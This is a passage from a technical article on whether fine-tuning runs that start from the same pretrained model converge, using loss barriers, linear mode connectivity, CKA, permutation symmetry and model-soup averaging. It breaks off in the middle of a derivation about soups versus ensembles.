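# Whether a pretrained model's shared starting point makes fine-tuned models converge to the same solution

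## What fine-tuning leaves to chance and what counts as the same solution

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network on a narrower task or dataset, after a far larger round of training on broad data called pretraining. Pretraining produces the pretrained model, or base model. Its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes, are the starting point for every fine-tuning run. Pretraining costs much more than fine-tuning, so one pretrained model usually has many fine-tuned versions.

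Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, with the same data and settings, can still differ because fine-tuning involves chance. Researchers disagree about whether the shared starting weights constrain separate runs enough to make them converge to the same solution, or whether chance can lead them to different ones. The answer depends largely on what "the same solution" means.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared many fine-tuned copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Every run started from the same public copy and learned the same task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. ("The cat scared the dog" does not follow from "The dog scared the cat", although the words are the same.) The runs differed only in the fine-tuning seed, which sets the random number generator. Runs like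 these usually score about the same on ordinary test sentences. But on a diagnostic set of sentence pairs with shared words and different meanings, some models did well, while others tended to accept the second sentence simply because it reused the words of the first.

### Where chance enters a run

Two such runs share the architecture, pretrained weights, dataset and settings, such as the size of each training step, so only a few things are left to chance.

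The first source of chance is the order of the data. Training proceeds in steps, each of which computes the loss, a number that grows with the network's errors, on a small batch of examples and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each shift depends on the weights left by earlier shifts, so the same examples in a different order lead to different final weights. Training for image models often includes random cropping or flipping of the pictures, which has a similar effect. Many runs also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step.

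Fine-tuning can also add new weights that start from random values. A classifier built on BERT, for example, needs a new output layer, which is initialized randomly. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of biases in language models, names batch order and parameter initialization as the two main ways a seed affects a fine-tuned model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the pretrained weights and trains two small matrices whose product is added to them, and one of these matrices normally starts from random values. Full fine-tuning of a language model to produce text needs no new layer, so it doesn't have this source of chance.

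Two runs with the same seed can still differ, because graphics processors may add up long lists of numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then changes the last digits of the sums. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, count this hardware effect among the random factors in training, along with batch sampling and data augmentation. Whether such tiny differences matter depends on how fast they grow. In their experiments on an image network with random starting weights, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make two otherwise identical runs diverge. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable.

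A training process is path-dependent if its outcome changes with chance details of this kind. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, test for this with a procedure they call instability analysis. They train a network up to some step, copy it, finish training both copies with different data orders, and compare the results. Fine-tuning one pretrained model twice is the same experiment, with the copies made at the end of pretraining. Whether the process counts as path-dependent depends on what is compared, because the copies can end with different weights and still give the same answers.

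### Five senses of "the same"

At least five comparisons are in use. The table runs from the strictest to the most practical.

| Sense | Two runs match if | Usual measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | every weight has the same value in both | distance between the two lists of weights |
| Basin | both lie in one region of low loss, where averaging them does no harm | loss barrier on the straight line between them |
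| Representation | the same inputs produce the same internal activations, apart from harmless relabelling | CKA |
| In-distribution answers | they answer alike on new inputs drawn like the training data | share of test items with the same answer |
| Out-of-distribution behaviour | they answer alike on inputs that differ systematically from the training data | accuracy or agreement on diagnostic sets |

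Much of the evidence depends on the measurements for basins and representations, so these need more explanation than distance between weights or agreement between answers.

### The loss barrier

Take two finished models with weights w1 and w2. For any fraction a between 0 and 1, the mixture a·w1 + (1−a)·w2 is itself a complete network, and one can run it on test data like any other. Moving a from 0 to 1 traces a straight line from one model to the other. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss along that line:

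B(w1, w2) = sup over a in [0,1] of { L(a·w1 + (1−a)·w2) − [a·L(w1) + (1−a)·L(w2)] }

Here L is the loss and "sup" means the largest value over all the mixtures. The bracketed term is the weighted average of the losses at the two ends.

Suppose the end losses are 0.40 and 0.44. Halfway along the line, their average is 0.42. If the halfway network has a loss of 0.90, averaging two good networks has produced a bad one. The rise at that point is 0.90 − 0.42 = 0.48, which is the barrier unless the rise is larger elsewhere on the line. If the halfway loss is 0.41, the difference is −0.01, so the midpoint is slightly better than the average and shows no barrier. This difference is zero at both ends of the line, so the barrier cannot be negative. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a barrier of zero as meaning that the line never rises above the average endpoint loss.

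Two models are linearly mode connected if the straight line between their weights has no barrier larger than noise. The threshold for noise is a convention. Frankle and colleagues tested 30 evenly spaced mixtures and counted a rise of less than 2% as no barrier. They used error rate instead of loss, and measured the rise from the mean of the two models' error rates. Using the mean matters a little when the two models perform unequally. In the example above, the worse model would be 0.02 above the mean even with no hump along the line. Small barriers reported in different papers are therefore hard to compare.

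A basin is a low-loss region of weights in which trained models can be mixed without a barrier, though formal definitions vary. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, define it roughly as a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) where most points have about the same loss and the loss rises just outside the boundary. Juneja and colleagues allow the loss to vary more within a basin. They require only that when any number of its models are mixed, the loss of the mixture doesn't exceed the weighted average of the models' losses by more than a small tolerance. This is a stronger condition than having no barriers between pairs, because three models can have no barrier between any two of them and still have a high loss when all three are mixed. Most experiments test only pairs. A clear barrier between two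 models is good evidence that they are in separate basins, but concluding that they share a basin because there is no barrier requires an extra assumption, as Altıntaş and colleagues acknowledge.

Neyshabur and colleagues restrict their definition to straight lines because almost every pair of networks could pass a test that allowed curved paths, which would make the test uninformative about any particular pair. Earlier work had found that curved paths of nearly constant loss join image networks even when their training began from different random weights, and Frankle and colleagues expected such paths between all the networks they examined. Straight lines also matter in practice because people merge models by averaging their weights, and the average lies on the straight line between them.

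Looking for a barrier on the straight line between two networks' weights can mislead, because networks that compute exactly the same function can still have a barrier between them. Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves a network to another place in weight space without changing its function (permutation symmetry).

### CKA and what it misses

A representation is the pattern of internal activations that a network produces for an input. Comparing two representations unit by unit makes little sense, because unit 17 in one network may not have the same function as unit 17 in the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) instead runs the same examples through both networks and measures, within each network, how similar the activations are for every pair of examples. Centered kernel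 alignment (CKA) then scores how well the two resulting tables of similarities match, from 0 to 1. The score is higher if, in both networks, two photographs of cats produce similar activations and a truck produces very different ones.

In the usual linear version, let X and Y hold the activations of the two networks, with one row per example, one column per unit, and the mean of each column subtracted. Then

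CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating the space of activations, reordering the units or multiplying all activations by a constant leaves the score unchanged. Stretching the space in one direction does alter it, even though the next layer could undo the stretch. Kornblith and colleagues accepted this deliberately. They proved that a measure which is indifferent to every invertible linear transformation cannot tell representations apart once a layer has at least as many units as there are examples.

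Linear CKA therefore gives most weight to whatever accounts for most of the activation. Suppose two networks encode the same two uncorrelated features, which have equal strength. One network has ten units for the first feature and one for the second, and the other has the reverse. Both hold the same information, and later layers could compute the same outputs from it, but their CKA is 20/101, or about 0.20. With a hundred copies instead of ten, it falls to 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows more generally that duplication alone can make the score tend to zero between networks that are exactly aligned by a looser criterion. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how irrelevant noise also lowers CKA between otherwise identical representations.

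High centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores can also mislead. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the standard score drifts towards 1 when units far outnumber examples, even for random, unrelated data, and that other researchers have raised or lowered the score at will without changing what the network does. A debiased version, which ranges from −1 to 1, addresses the drift but was not designed to resist deliberate manipulation. A single CKA value is therefore weak evidence. Comparing scores is more informative, for instance when two fine-tuned models score far higher with each other than two models trained from scratch do, at the same layer and on the same inputs.

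### Which kinds of sameness imply which

Two models with identical weights are the same in every other sense, but runs with different seeds do not end with identical weights. The distance between their weights is a poor substitute test. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned image models on four tasks and generally found no barrier between two runs, yet on three of the four tasks the two models ended farther from each other than a fine-tuned model was from the pretrained weights. Models can evidently share a basin and still be far apart. In the language models that Altıntaş and colleagues fine-tuned, the distance between weights showed little or no correlation with the height of the barrier.

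A shared basin does not imply identical representations either. Altıntaş and colleagues found that pairs with zero barrier still differ in their CKA, and they suspect this is because such pairs perform differently on individual examples. The barrier is calculated from an average loss, which can stay flat while errors move from one example to another. Two networks with similar representations may also sit in different basins because they order their units differently.

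*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), gives one dependable rule relating representations to outputs. If two models give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the difference comes from the final layer alone. But models with dissimilar representations can still give similar outputs.

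*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can assign nearly equal probabilities even when no linear map lines up their internal vectors. The proof covers models that score each possible output by multiplying an internal vector for the input with a vector for that output, as language models do when they predict the next word. If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities on all inputs, and their vectors span the whole space, their internal vectors are the same up to an invertible linear map. To show that nearly equal probabilities are not enough, the proof constructs a second model by rearranging the first model's output vectors and moving the clusters of inputs along with them. It then lengthens all the output vectors in both models, which makes both more and more confident of the same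 answers and shrinks the gap between their probabilities towards zero. The internal vectors for the inputs don't change as the output vectors lengthen, so no linear map lines them up.

The theorem's guarantee for models with exactly the same outputs seldom applies, because real models agree only approximately. Even when it applies, it allows the models' internal representations to differ by a linear map. Some linear maps change the CKA score, so two models with identical outputs could score below 1. The theorem also shows that models with near-identical outputs can differ internally, but it does not assume a shared starting point, so it leaves open whether fine-tuning one pretrained model twice ever produces such a pair.

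Two models can be equally accurate and still give different answers on many items. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, illustrate this with two models that are each right 60% of the time but give the same prediction on only 20% of the items. On a yes-or-no task, this happens when the models never get the same item wrong: each errs on a different 40% of the items, so they disagree on 80%. The paper therefore measures consistency, the share of test items on which two models give the same prediction. For five fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, average consistency ranged from about 68% to 98%, depending on the task.

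The last step, from familiar inputs to unfamiliar ones, is the least safe. In-distribution test inputs are new examples drawn like the training data, while out-of-distribution inputs differ from it systematically. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) built both kinds into one task. They pretrained small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, then fine-tuned the models to compute the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning problem, the four cities were either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world. New problems of that kind are in-distribution, while problems that mix cities from both groups are out-of-distribution.

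Across 278 models, the median in-distribution accuracy was 0.89. Peak accuracy on the mixed problems ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and models that never learned to handle these problems did as well on familiar ones as models that learned to. These models came from separate pretraining runs, so the spread doesn't measure the effect of the fine-tuning seed, but it does show that ordinary test scores are a poor guide to behaviour on other kinds of input. A plausible reason, given by Klabunde and colleagues, is that two models may agree on a test set because its items are easy, and unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify their differences. Out-of-distribution tests also vary, so two models may agree on one set of unfamiliar inputs and disagree on another.

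Many apparent contradictions in the literature come from treating evidence of sameness in one of these senses as evidence of sameness in another. Researchers have taken three positions. Based on experiments with image models, Neyshabur and colleagues hold that the shared starting point determines the solution, because fine-tuned runs stay in one basin, have similar features and make similar mistakes. Juneja and colleagues hold that fine-tuned models can still differ in important ways, since changing the seed can put text classifiers in separate basins, where they behave differently on unfamiliar sentences. Yang and Park hold that the representation a model forms during its pretraining run largely determines how it generalizes after fine-tuning, and that the fine-tuning seed has a much smaller effect.

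## How pretraining breaks symmetries and limits where fine-tuning goes

Two networks trained from different random weights usually have a high loss barrier between them, while two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model often have none. This is partly because pretraining has already determined what each hidden unit does, and every fine-tuning run starts from that arrangement. Fine-tuning also tends to move the weights only a short distance, and over short distances a network behaves almost like a linear model, which has no barriers.

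### Many copies of one function

A simple example is a network with one input x and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by its input weight and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network multiplies each result by an output weight and adds the products. With input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1), the first unit outputs x when x is positive, the second outputs −x when x is negative, and the network computes |x|.

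Swapping the two units gives input weights (−1, 1) and the same output weights. The function is still |x|, but averaging the two networks' weights gives input weights (0, 0), so the output is zero for every x. A weighted average with fraction a of the original network's weights computes |2a − 1|·|x|. Along the straight line between the two networks, the output therefore shrinks to zero at the midpoint and then grows back, which produces a barrier.

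In general, let W be the input weights of a layer, with one row per unit, b its biases, and V the weights of the next layer. Reordering the units with a permutation matrix P replaces W with PW, b with Pb and V with VPᵀ. ReLU acts on each unit separately and PᵀP is the identity, so the two reorderings cancel and the network's output stays the same.

A layer of n units has n! orderings, which is about 10^1166 for n = 512. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count about 10^3498 equivalent copies of a network with three such layers, and 10^55109 of ResNet-50, a common image network. Their upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10^82.

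ReLU networks also have a scaling symmetry, because doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Most work on barriers ignores this symmetry on the grounds that training tends to balance the weights of successive layers. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) found in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that this balancing is incomplete. Even with a penalty on large weights, the small networks they tested never reached the rescaling with the smallest weights.

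### How training picks one copy

Random initialization draws the weights of all units in a layer from the same distribution, so every ordering of the units is equally likely at the start. Training preserves the initial ordering because the update to a unit depends on its weights and the rest of the network, but not on its position in the layer. Permuting the starting weights and repeating the run with the same data order therefore permutes the final weights in the same way. As Ainsworth and colleagues put it, only the random seed determines which of the equivalent permuted networks a run reaches.

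In the |x| example, suppose both output weights start positive, and the input weights start at 0.3 for unit 1 and −0.2 for unit 2. Positive inputs activate only unit 1, so errors on those inputs adjust only unit 1, and training will normally turn it into the unit for positive x. If the signs of the input weights were reversed, training would end at the same solution with the two units swapped.

Units in a large network don't have such clear roles at the start, but some evidence suggests that their ordering settles early. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports that a single permutation gives low barriers between two separately trained networks at every matching step of their training. Ainsworth and colleagues also cite a concurrent result by Benzing and others, in which a permutation found at the end of training already connected the networks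 at initialization. However, Altıntaş and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the permutations that align two networks are least stable early in training. The first training steps therefore seem to settle part of the ordering.

By the end of pretraining, the units have distinct functions. Fine-tuning could reorder them only by swapping the functions of, say, units 17 and 40. During the swap, the network would probably lose much of what it had learned, and the completed swap would not lower the loss. Unit 17 in one fine-tuned model therefore normally corresponds to unit 17 in another, and averaging the models combines each unit with a slightly different version of itself.

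Tam, Bansal and Raffel (2023) observe in *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* that merging models by simply averaging their weights can work well when the models share an architecture and an initialization. Many models do. Tam et al. count over a thousand specialized image generators built on Stable Diffusion XL.

### Aligning networks that were trained apart

If independently trained networks differ mainly in the order of their units, reordering the units of one network should remove the barrier between them. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that when networks are wide enough, nearly all the solutions that training reaches belong to a set in which any two can be joined without a barrier after permuting the units of one.

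A realistic network has too many permutations to search, so Entezari and colleagues relied partly on an indirect test. They compared the barriers between independently trained networks with the barriers between random permutations of a single trained network. If independent runs differ only in the order of their units, the two sets of barriers should be similar, and across more than 3,000 networks they largely were. The proof accompanying their conjecture covers only wide, untrained networks with one hidden layer.

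Their measurements before realignment also show that the barrier depends strongly on depth. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the barrier was about 0.02 for a network with one hidden layer and about 0.89 for an 18-layer ResNet. The ResNet barrier is close to the error rate of random guessing among ten digits, although each of the deep networks misread fewer than 1% of the test digits.

Ainsworth and colleagues gave three practical methods for finding permutations. The first runs the same examples through both networks and pairs the units whose activations match best. The second uses only the weights. It finds the best ordering for one layer while holding the others fixed, then moves to another layer, and repeats until nothing improves. An exact solution is computationally intractable, but this approximation takes seconds to minutes. The third trains the permutation to lower the loss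 at the midpoint between the two networks, which gives slightly better results but takes much more computation.

With these methods they removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST. They were also the first to show a zero barrier between two independently trained ResNets, using the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, but the ResNets had to be much wider than the standard size. On ImageNet, a far larger photograph collection, the barrier fell by only 67%.

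Even good alignment leaves units that only partly match. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) found in *REPAIR* that the activations of paired units typically have a correlation of about 0.4. Averaging two signals with equal variance and correlation c multiplies the variance by (1 + c)/2, which is 0.7 for c = 0.4. A 30% loss of variance in one layer may be harmless, but the loss compounds with depth, and in a 35-layer network the final activations were nearly constant. Rescaling each unit of the averaged network to restore its normal variance cut the barrier between two aligned ResNet-50s on ImageNet from 76% to 20%. Much of the apparent barrier had therefore come from weakened signals, which reordering units could not fix on its own.

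Later work has narrowed the conjecture without settling it. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) points out that barriers remain between narrower models after alignment, and that convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, are often not connected at all. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* argues that the evidence concerns pairs of networks, and that a permutation that aligns network B with network A may not align it with network C. Theory confirms that width matters. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu show that for two-layer networks, the barrier after permutation falls, rises and falls again as the network widens, a pattern called double descent.

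*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, in a family of networks without ReLU or any other nonlinearity, paths of zero loss connect all the zero-loss solutions once permutations are allowed. These paths may curve, so the result doesn't guarantee that averaging weights works.

A failed search doesn't prove that no suitable permutation exists, because there are too many to try them all. But Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no permutation can connect. Ordinary training doesn't seem to find such solutions, so the absence of barriers must depend on how training works as well as on the architecture's symmetry. The researchers regard permutation symmetry as a necessary but incomplete explanation.

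### How much shared training is enough

A second way to obtain linearly connected models is to let two models share the early part of their training, which *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) calls spawning. Frankle and colleagues measured how long that part has to be for image classifiers using their instability analysis, in which two copies of a partly trained network finish training separately. Each result averages three initializations with three pairings of runs.

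When the copies were made at initialization, only LeNet, the smallest network, was stable. For the others, error on the line between the two trained copies rose to the level of random guessing, even though both had started from identical weights. Making the copies later in training reduced this rise in error, and every network became stable well before the end of training.

| Network | Dataset | Point from which copies had no barrier in test error |
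|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | initialization |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000, or 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000, or 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28, or 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18, or 20% |

Barriers in training error took longer to disappear on ImageNet. By that measure, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 was unstable at every copying point tested.

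Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full length of a normal run after the copying point, restarting the learning-rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so the pattern came from the network's state when it was copied.

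The stable region also matters for pruning, which removes weights from a network. According to the summary in *Model Merging*, linearly connected solutions from one initialization share the same "winning ticket", a sparse part of the network that can reach full accuracy when trained alone.

A finished pretrained model is far past the point at which these networks became stable, so fine-tuning runs could plausibly converge to the same solution. But Frankle and colleagues continued training on the same task, whereas fine-tuning changes the data and often the loss. A network that is stable when training continues on the same task can still be unstable when it is trained on a new one.

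### Why short moves avoid barriers

Fine-tuning generally takes fewer and smaller steps than pretraining. Let w0 be the pretrained weights and d the change that fine-tuning makes to them. If d is small, the output for an input x is approximately

f(x; w0 + d) ≈ f(x; w0) + g(x)·d

where g(x), the gradient, lists how fast the output changes with each weight at w0. For a given x, both f(x; w0) and g(x) are fixed. The output is therefore a linear function of the change in weights, even though it may be a complicated function of x.

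Now suppose that two fine-tuning runs end at weights w1 and w2, with outputs f1 and f2. Under the approximation, a mixture of their weights produces the same mixture of their outputs, a·f1 + (1−a)·f2. With a squared loss, the average of (output − target)² over the examples, a little algebra gives

L(mixture) = a·L(w1) + (1−a)·L(w2) − a(1−a)·average of (f1 − f2)²

The last term can only lower the loss, so the loss is convex in the weights and the barrier is zero. Where the two models disagree, the mixture's loss is lower than the weighted average of their losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, is also convex in the network's outputs, so the barrier is again zero, though this exact formula no longer applies.

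In one special case, two runs with different data orders must end with identical weights if both use plain gradient descent and bring the squared loss to zero. Each step changes the weights by some combination of the lists g(x) for the training examples. A large network has many changes d that fit the fine-tuning data exactly, but only one of them, the smallest, is such a combination. The argument fails if training stops early, if the output layer is randomly initialized, or if the optimizer rescales the step for each weight separately, as Adam does.

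Real fine-tuning doesn't reach this ideal. As described above, Neyshabur and colleagues found that two fine-tuned image models were often farther from each other than from the pretrained weights. We would expect this if the two runs moved equal distances in unrelated directions, which would leave their endpoints √2 (about 1.41) times as far from each other as from the start. The distances are compatible with both runs making short moves, but not with both reaching the same smallest change.

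The linear approximation fails when the products of weight changes become too large to ignore. In the |x| network, the unit for positive x has input and output weights of 1, so it multiplies positive x by 1. If training adds d to both weights, the multiplier becomes (1 + d)² = 1 + 2d + d², and the approximation drops d². For d = 0.01 the error is 0.0001. For d = 1 the true multiplier is 4 and the approximation gives 3. The approximation is even less accurate when a change makes the input weight negative, because the unit then responds to negative x instead of positive x. Swapping the order of the two units requires this kind of change.

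Whether a move is short enough for the approximation to hold therefore depends on how sharply the network's output curves around w0. Large steps, long fine-tuning and a task that doesn't suit the pretrained features all make the approximation less reliable. Training only the output layer on frozen features makes it exact, because the output is then linear in the trained weights. For networks trained from scratch, Altıntaş and colleagues cite evidence that such a linear model describes training fairly well after an early chaotic phase.

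### Reusing old features or learning new ones

A network that stays within the linear approximation keeps its pretrained features almost fixed and only recombines them. Theorists call this lazy learning, and they call learning that changes the features rich learning. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, ICML 2026) works out when fine-tuning is lazy and when it is rich.

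The analysis uses a network simple enough to solve exactly. Each input has its own path to the output through two successive weights, whose product is the input's coefficient. (The full model gives each input two such paths, one for positive coefficients and one for negative ones.) Pretraining fits the network perfectly to one task. Fine-tuning starts from the learned first-layer weights, with the output weights reset to a fixed size, and continues until the network fits a second task perfectly.

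Many sets of coefficients fit the second task. Anguita and colleagues prove that training selects the set with the lowest total penalty, and that the penalty for using an input depends on its pretrained coefficient and on the scale of the initial weights. Reusing an input that mattered in pretraining usually adds a smaller penalty. Intuitively, the input already has a large first-layer weight, so a small output weight is enough to give it a large effect.

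In one limiting case, the penalty is the sum of (new coefficient)²/(size of pretrained coefficient). Suppose two coefficients had pretrained values of 4 and 1, and the fine-tuning data require only that they add up to 5. The penalty is then lowest at 4 and 1, which preserves the old proportions. If the penalty did not depend on pretraining and were just the sum of the squared coefficients, the network would learn 2.5 and 2.5.

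The settings that decide between these outcomes are the overall scale of the weights before pretraining, the relative scale of the two layers at that time, and the size of the reset output weights. They lead to four regimes:

| Regime | Settings that lead to it | What fine-tuning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | small overall scale, first layer larger than the second | pretrained features with little adaptation |
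| Lazy, independent of pretraining | very large overall scale or large reset output weights | many features, whatever pretraining used |
| Rich, independent of pretraining | first layer much smaller than the second, output weights reset near zero | a few features, old or new |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | intermediate relative scale | a few features, preferably pretrained ones |

No setting maximizes both feature reuse and the preference for few features, and the best compromise depends on the task. If fine-tuning needs only a small subset of the pretrained features, scaling down the first layer relative to the second helps, because the network can then drop the features it doesn't need. In this model, the relative scale of the layers doesn't affect the solution that pretraining reaches, but it changes what fine-tuning learns. Two pretrained models could therefore perform identically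 but respond differently to the same fine-tuning.

Anguita and colleagues tested whether this holds in a realistic network. They pretrained an 18-layer ResNet on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the remaining two, repeating this for fifty random splits. Smaller initial weights in the early layers improved performance on new images, as did a smaller overall scale. Shrinking the output layer after pretraining helped when the amount of fine-tuning data was moderate. The ranking of individual scales was not always consistent, and the experiment did not control how many features the tasks shared, so it supports the direction of the theory more than its details.

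The theory's penalty has a single lowest point, so the pretrained weights, the data and the settings determine one solution, even in the rich regimes where features change. But the analysis assumes infinitely small steps, each computed on all the data. It leaves out the data order and every other effect of the fine-tuning seed, so it doesn't show whether those effects would lead real runs to different solutions.

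### A divergence that reordering does not repair

Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network from the same initialization. The copies started with the same units in the same order but still ended with a high barrier between them, which is a problem for any explanation based on symmetry alone. Early training could have shuffled the units differently in the two runs, in which case realigning the units should remove the barrier.

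Altıntaş and colleagues applied the weight-matching method from *Git Re-Basin* to ResNet-20 networks that were identical except for a tiny change early in training, and the barriers between them did not fall. The same method does lower barriers between networks with different random starts, at least somewhat, so they conclude that the diverging runs had probably learned different functions. They could not rule out that a search using more compute would find a better permutation.

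The experiment shows that two runs can end up in different basins even when their units share the same ordering. A different ordering is therefore an unlikely explanation for why Juneja and colleagues found text classifiers in separate basins after fine-tuning from the same copy of BERT. The ResNet result cannot rule it out for BERT, however, because the experiment concerns small image networks early in their first training, when runs are far less stable than in fine-tuning.

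## The case that fine-tuned models share one solution

Defenders of convergence claim that the shared starting point keeps every fine-tuning run in one basin. If so, the fine-tuning seed affects only where in that basin a run stops.

### Two runs from one image model

Neyshabur and colleagues made this case using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it on four kinds of images, listed here from most to least similar to ImageNet's photographs: other photographs, clip art, chest X-rays and quick sketches. The X-rays came from CheXpert and the rest from DomainNet, which labels its photographs "real". For comparison, they trained the same network on each task from random weights.

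They generally found no barrier between two fine-tuned runs, and some mixtures of the two models scored slightly better than either one. Two runs from random weights had a clear barrier even when they started from the same random weights, so a shared starting point was not enough without pretraining. This agrees with the results of Frankle and colleagues.

The X-ray models eventually began to overfit, so Neyshabur and colleagues tested both the best and the last checkpoint of each run. They found a small barrier even between the two checkpoints of a single run when the model was trained from random weights, but none when it was fine-tuned.

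They also measured how flat the basin was by extending the line past both fine-tuned models until it reached the edge. On the "real" photographs, the average test error inside the basin was 21.1%, and models there differed from that average by a mean of at most about 0.4 percentage points. The deviations for clip art and sketches were similarly small. Pairs of models trained from random weights didn't share a basin under any reasonable tolerance.

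The fine-tuned models also tended to fail on the same images. Neyshabur and colleagues counted the test images that only one model of a pair got wrong, and found fewer when both models were fine-tuned than when one was fine-tuned and the other was trained from random weights. In the mixed pairs, the images that only the fine-tuned model got wrong were mostly ambiguous, while those that only the other model got wrong were often easy.

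Fine-tuned models ended closer together in weight space than models trained from random weights, but closeness alone cannot explain why fine-tuned models share a basin. On the "real" photographs, two fine-tuned models ended 193 units apart, against 815 for two models trained from random weights. On the X-rays the gap was much smaller, 200 against 255, yet the models trained from random weights still had a barrier between them. Raw distance also depends on the scale of the weights, which a ReLU network can change without changing its function.

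The feature comparison, which covers only the X-rays, also gives mixed results. The table lists CKA scores at five depths, where layers 1 to 4 are successive groups of layers.

| Pair of models | First convolution | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned models | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| A fine-tuned model and the pretrained model | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
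| Two models trained from random weights | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Neyshabur and colleagues describe the two fine-tuned models as highly similar across layers. That fits layer 1 but not layer 4, where the score of 0.16 is low in absolute terms, though still about four times the score for random starts. CKA can exaggerate differences, as explained above, so the exact value deserves little weight. The decline with depth still weakens the case for a single solution, because on this task the two runs shared early features but had much less in common near the output.

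The second row of the table supports convergence better than the raw scores do. At every depth, the two fine-tuned models resemble each other more than a fine-tuned model resembles the pretrained one. If each run had drifted away from the pretrained features in its own random direction, we would expect the two fine-tuned models to resemble each other less than either resembles the pretrained one. Fine-tuning seems to have changed the features partly in the same way in both runs, so the similarity is not only inherited from the pretrained model.

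### Why averaging is a test

The average of two models is the midpoint of the line between them, so if it performs well, that is evidence against a barrier there. Averaging many models tests a point inside the region they enclose, which comparing pairs cannot do.

In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) cite the shared-basin result of Neyshabur and colleagues as the inspiration for averaging models on a larger scale. They worked mainly with CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with text. In one experiment they fine-tuned it twice on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The pretrained model and the two fine-tuned models define a plane in weight space, and they evaluated networks across it. The loss formed a single bowl whose lowest point was not at any of the three models. Test error had the same shape on ImageNet and on five image datasets that differ systematically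 from it.

They then fine-tuned 72 models with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the amount of data augmentation. Averaging the weights of all 72 produced a model that scored 79.97% on ImageNet, slightly below the best single model's 80.38%. Its mean accuracy on the five shifted collections was 51.45%, compared with 47.83% for that single model. Frankle and colleagues had found that accuracy fell to chance partway between ImageNet networks that shared only their random starting weights, so a score near 80% would be very surprising if the 72 models were scattered over many basins.

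The better-known result comes from the "greedy soup", which adds models to an average in order of accuracy and keeps each one only if accuracy on held-out images doesn't fall. It kept 5 of the 72 models and scored 81.03%. With a much larger image network, it kept 14 of 58 and reached 90.94%, then a record for ImageNet. But it discards any model that lowers the average's accuracy, so its scores are weak evidence about whether all the fine-tuned models share a basin. The plain average of all 72 is a better test, though it scores lower.

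Some of the discarded models lay behind barriers. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers mainly when fine-tuning at a high learning rate carried the weights far from their starting point, and those models were also less accurate. The gains were smaller for text. With 32 fine-tuned models per task, the greedy soup improved BERT on two of four tasks, by 0.7 and 0.5 points, and left it unchanged on the other two. T5, Google's text-generating language model, improved on all four.

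To explain when averaging works, Wortsman and colleagues compare the averaged network (the soup) with an ensemble, which runs both models and averages their outputs. Ensembles often beat their members, so a soup that performs like an ensemble should beat them too. For a mixture with fraction a, they derive the approximation

L(soup) − L(ensemble) ≈ a(1−a)/2 · (−C + β²V)

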